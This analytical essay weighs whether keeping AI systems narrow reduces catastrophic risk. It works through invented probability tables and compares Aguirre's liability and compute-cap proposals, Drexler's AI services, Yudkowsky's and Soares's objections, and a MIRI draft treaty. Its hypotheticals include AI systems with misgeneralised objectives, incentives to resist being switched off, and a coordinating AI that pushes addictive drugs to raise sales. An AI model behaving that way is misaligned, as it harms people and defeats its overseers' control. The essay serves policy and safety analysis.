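Keeping AI systems narrow would weaken one premise of the sharp left turn argument, that capabilities will spread to domains the system wasn't trained in. It would not make every system safe, because a superhuman specialist could still do great harm in a few open domains. How much it helps depends on how much of the risk comes from general reasoners, and on whether anyone can keep systems narrow for long.

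### Two routes to a catastrophe

Invented numbers make the comparison easier. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that an AI system's capabilities will spread far beyond its training. If they do, there is a 0.6 chance that its alignment fails, and if it fails, a 0.5 chance that nobody corrects it in time. Suppose also that governments could cap the computing power used to train AI, which would reduce the chance that capabilities spread from 0.5 to 0.05.

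A narrow system can cause a catastrophe without its capabilities spreading to other domains. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that it has a wrong objective and a 0.5 chance that nobody corrects this in time. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.15 times the chance that an uncorrected error causes one, which depends on the system's domain.

| Route | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
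| General reasoner, no cap | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| General reasoner, with cap | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Specialist in a safer domain | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Specialist in a dangerous domain | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.03 |

The general reasoner is more dangerous in either case if there is no cap. With the cap, the specialist in the dangerous domain is twice as likely as the general reasoner to cause a catastrophe. The two are equally dangerous if the specialist's domain has a 0.1 chance of permitting a catastrophe.

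If the two routes are independent and the narrow system works in the dangerous domain, the cap reduces the total risk by three quarters, from about 17.6% to 4.5%, although it reduces the risk from general reasoners by nine tenths. A world that relied on narrow AI would also have many specialist systems. Ten independent specialists in safer domains would together have about a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.997^10), the same as one specialist in the dangerous domain.

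For many specialists, a 0.5 chance that a fault goes uncorrected is probably too pessimistic. The warehouse router's operators could find its fault in an afternoon, and the router could not resist them. If better testing cut the chance to 0.1, the risk from the specialist in the dangerous domain would fall from 0.03 to 0.006. Capping training would not produce that improvement. But for a security program whose work no expert can judge, 0.5 might be about right.

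Nobody has measured any of these chances. The benefit of the cap depends on the assumption that it would prevent most general reasoners from appearing, everywhere and for as long as they remained dangerous.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He does not treat generality as dangerous by itself. A system has strong autonomy if it can take complex actions in the world without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it does many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

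Developers could make a system safer by leaving out any one of generality, autonomy and high capability. A narrow system's capabilities do not spread to new domains. A general system without autonomy could still have a wrong objective, but people would have to act on its output, which gives them a chance to notice the problem. A weak system, such as a limited personal assistant, could be both general and autonomous and still be unable to do much harm.

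Aguirre would enforce this partly through liability law. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even without proof of negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A narrow system would qualify for a "safe harbor", meaning it would fall under the ordinary rules, which require proof of fault. To qualify, its makers must have designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. The developer would set out the evidence in a safety case, and an agency or accredited auditor would decide whether to approve it.

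He also proposes licensing rules that become stricter with each property in which a system is strong. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, so its developers could train it freely, and any conditions on its release would depend on its risks and uses. A program that attacked networks autonomously and more skillfully than any human expert would be strong in two properties despite being narrow. Its developers would have to register it before training, then show through a safety case and independent audits that the risk of major harm was acceptably low.

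These rules would address some of the risk from both specialists and general reasoners. Aguirre says that an AI with expert knowledge of virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. But he mentions this in a footnote and does not say how regulators should identify other dangerous domains. In the invented calculation, the choice of which domains count as dangerous matters as much as the cap.

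The boundary between narrow and general systems could also be hard to maintain. Aguirre defines a passive system as one that still largely can't act by itself after modest modification. His definition of a narrow system has no such condition, though an auditor would presumably want to know whether a little extra training could make the system more general. A general model that a company uses only for programming should not count as narrow, because he judges generality partly by what a system can do without specific training. He concedes that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

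To guard against such mistakes, he proposes limiting computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Only a few companies make the specialized chips, and the chips could include a lock that allowed a certain amount of computation before the user needed new permission. A regulator could then check compliance without reading anybody's data.

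### Services with limited tasks

A system can have broad knowledge and still do only one job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of translation, which benefits from knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and many other subjects. A superhuman translator might know more about the world than any person, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many such services, which people combine as they need them.

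This proposal mainly challenges the premise that capable systems have reasons to resist being switched off. Drexler argues that a system needs to preserve itself or acquire resources only if its goals extend indefinitely into the future. A translation system whose goal is to translate one page gains nothing by still running after it finishes. He also separates development from use, so the system would not keep learning by itself after release, and its developers could test a stable product before anybody relied on it.

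However, a limited task does not guarantee a limited objective. Training scores the translator one text at a time, but it might learn a broader objective that gives the same results in training, such as getting good ratings from as many readers as possible. Drexler answers that training for efficiency as well as quality would remove any computation that did not improve the translation. This should help where the extra computation uses enough resources to affect the score. The example of the agent that collected useless keys suggests that it may not help where the habit did not lower the score during training.

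Drexler relies on engineering more than law to keep services within their limits. Developers would restrict each service's information and resources, test it, and monitor it after release. But he acknowledges "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, so his proposal gives a regulator many ways to reduce risk without a simple test for whether a particular system is allowed.

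### Narrow systems in combination

Drexler defines his AI services as collectively able to do everything a general AI could, and they include one that develops new services. If someone asks for help in a field that no existing service covers, the collection can build a system for it. The collection is therefore a general reasoner in the sense the sharp left turn argument requires, even if no single service is.

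Unlike a single general AI, a collection of narrow systems need not pursue one objective. A system that translates and one that designs aircraft can each finish their work without contributing to a common plan. But Drexler warns that connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and says this needs further study.

Suppose a drug company connects a service that designs molecules, another that orders ingredients and laboratory work, and a third that writes messages to doctors. A coordinating program decides how to use them and is scored on the next year's sales. It might find that addictive drugs sell best when the messages make them sound harmless. Each service could pass its own tests, since the molecule works, the ingredients arrive and the message is persuasive. The harm comes from the coordinator's objective, and the coordinator doesn't need to understand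 chemistry to cause it.

Testing each service separately would not reveal such a problem, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten services form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while 100 form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Developers would have to limit which services can communicate, or inspect what they send each other.

*Keep the Future Human* also recommends combining components, as long as people can follow how they work together. Aguirre prefers that components communicate in ways people understand, even when other ways would be more efficient. He counts the training of every contributing model as part of the computing power behind an answer, so a developer could not avoid the cap by dividing a large model into smaller ones.

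This accounting would not flag a combination of small specialized systems. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and training AlphaFold about 2 × 10^20. Ten systems of AlphaFold's size would use about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, 500,000 times less than his cap allows. Regulators would have to judge such a combination by what it could do.

### Whether narrow systems are too weak to help

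Even if one company kept all its systems narrow, another could build a general reasoner. Yudkowsky argues in point 5 of his list (MIRI's edition) that building a weak, safe system does not solve the problem, because somebody else will later build a stronger one. His example is a sponge, which is very safe, but building one does not stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later.

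He concludes that developers have to align a system powerful enough for a "pivotal use", an action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AI. His example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on. He does not recommend this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. In point 7 he says no system weak enough to be safe could do anything comparable.

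With the invented numbers, one company's restraint reduces the risk only slightly, and most of the benefit comes only when almost every company takes part. Suppose the 0.5 chance that capabilities spread comes from five companies, each with an independent chance of about 0.13. If one of them builds only narrow systems, the combined chance falls to about 0.43, and the risk from general reasoners falls from 0.15 to about 0.13. If four of the five build only narrow systems, the risk falls to about 0.04.

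Soares made a similar objection to Drexler's proposal in 2022. He expected that either the separate services would lack the heart of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He thought Drexler was trying to avoid the hard problem rather than solve it. Soares wrote this as a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

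AlphaFold shows that a system can be very useful to science without general intelligence. But Soares was asking whether narrow services could help people end the danger from general AI, and predicting protein shapes does not do that. Even if the services were useful, he expected systems without Drexler's restrictions to begin improving rapidly and end the world before people and their services could prevent it.

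Drexler expects the useful services to come first, because they are easier to build than a general agent that improves itself. He thinks such an agent would add little once the services existed, so companies would have little reason to build one. If somebody did build one, security services could help contain it. Yet he writes that general agents will probably appear unless people actively prevent them. The two sides therefore disagree largely about which kind of system will become powerful first, and neither had much evidence.

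Yudkowsky's and Soares's objections both assume that nobody will stop the other developers. If governments stopped them, narrow systems would not need to be powerful enough to do it themselves.

### An agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty for this purpose. They published it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and presented a shorter paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Soares commented on earlier versions. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades.

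The treaty would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China also paused but the pause wasn't enforced more widely, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developers used only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Even with 16 H100s, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week.

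None of these limits directly measures how narrow a system is. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to restrict training by what the resulting system could do, but nobody can predict this reliably, so they limit computing power instead. The treaty distinguishes narrow from general AI mainly in its rules on research. It would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose systems but encourage specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robotics. Its technical body could also let developers of medical technology or self-driving cars exceed the training limit under supervision.

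By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were already public. The treaty would let people keep using existing general models but prohibit large amounts of further training. It would therefore try to stop AI from becoming more generally capable, without replacing general models with narrow ones.

In August 2025, the treaty's drafters thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research themselves. But general models now do much of the automated work in AI research, so inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as what people trained. The draft treaty's commentary says that monitoring use is much harder than detecting the training of a new model, and that delay will make it harder still.

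### How long a cap could last

Yudkowsky had considered an agreement of this kind in point 4 of his list. He says that if all the powerful developers held back together, this would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress stopped completely everywhere. Otherwise, better methods would gradually let weaker developers do what the powerful ones had held back from doing, with less computing power.

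Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three every year. Suppose a dangerous general system would take 10^27 FLOP to train with present methods. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training would leave a thousandfold gap, but at this rate the gap would close in a little over six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years' progress at the estimated rate.

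This is why the treaty would restrict research on training methods and more efficient AI chips. If the restrictions slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.2, the same thousandfold gap would last about 38 years. Aguirre's plan would let an international agency lower the cap as methods improved, but lowering it becomes harder when a dangerous training run needs only hardware that many people own.

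Research is harder to inspect than a data center. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. They accept that a secret project might still succeed. A method that used little computing power would also weaken the treaty, because governments could no longer track chips to find out who was using the method.

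The larger obstacle is that governments have not agreed to any of this. The drafters say the political will does not yet exist and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. Until most countries accept binding limits, Yudkowsky's objection still applies to a company that builds only narrow systems.

### Dangerous specialists that a treaty would allow

A treaty could work as intended and still leave most of the risk from specialist systems. AlphaFold's training used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the compute in the smallest run the treaty would monitor. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could do that much computation in a few hours. A biological design model with a wrong objective might need no more compute than that, in which case inspectors would not see its training run.

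The treaty would also encourage the use of AI for drug discovery. That would include Armstrong's imaginary drug-designing AI, which reduced future deaths by reducing the future population. Its developers would still need approval to sell the drug, but in Armstrong's story the regulators approved it.

A cap might increase the number of powerful specialists. Aguirre expects companies that cannot build larger models to invest in smaller, more specialized ones. If this created ten dangerous specialists instead of one, the invented risk figure for them would rise from 3% to about 26% (1 − 0.97^10), an increase larger than the reduction from the cap. This case is pessimistic because it assumes that the ten fail independently and that each is corrected no better than before. It is still a good reason to regulate dangerous domains separately, as Aguirre suggests for virology, with tests of the system's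 objective and limits on who can act on its output.

### Specialists against general models

Companies and governments will be more willing to keep AI narrow if specialized models perform as well as general ones. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized models to usually outperform general ones when resources are limited. Aguirre argues that giving scientists better specialized tools would preserve most of the benefits of AI, although some cures would arrive later.

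Mathematics may be an exception to that argument. By March 2025, according to *Keep the Future Human*, OpenAI's o3, a general model with extra training in reasoning, had reportedly solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test designed to challenge elite mathematicians. Broad training apparently did not stop o3 from solving these problems, perhaps because people write mathematics down in text that a language model can learn from. Mathematics also seems suited to specialists, because a proof checker can judge results exactly and the work need not involve the outside world, but the score does not show how a specialist would have done on the same problems.

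Specialized models remain much more important in protein science, although general models have begun to design proteins too. AlphaFold took little compute to train, an advantage that would be hard to match with a general model. Much of the relevant information is also in the form of sequences and atomic positions, which are hard to describe in ordinary text.

These results come from a world where companies can spend enormous amounts of computing power on general models. A strict cap would make computing power scarce, which might make specialized models more competitive again. But the treaty would allow existing general models to stay in use, so a mathematician could keep using the best one available when the treaty took effect. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth without larger successors.

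The best-performing system under a cap might not be fully narrow. Aguirre suggests that developers could spend half of their allowance on general training and half on one field, which might produce a superhuman specialist with near-human general ability. Such a system would be useful for tasks where a pure specialist fails for lack of background knowledge, such as driving, which requires a broad understanding of the world to handle rare events safely. It would also know about its operators and be able to learn some new domains, so competition for better performance could weaken the restrictions meant to make it safe.
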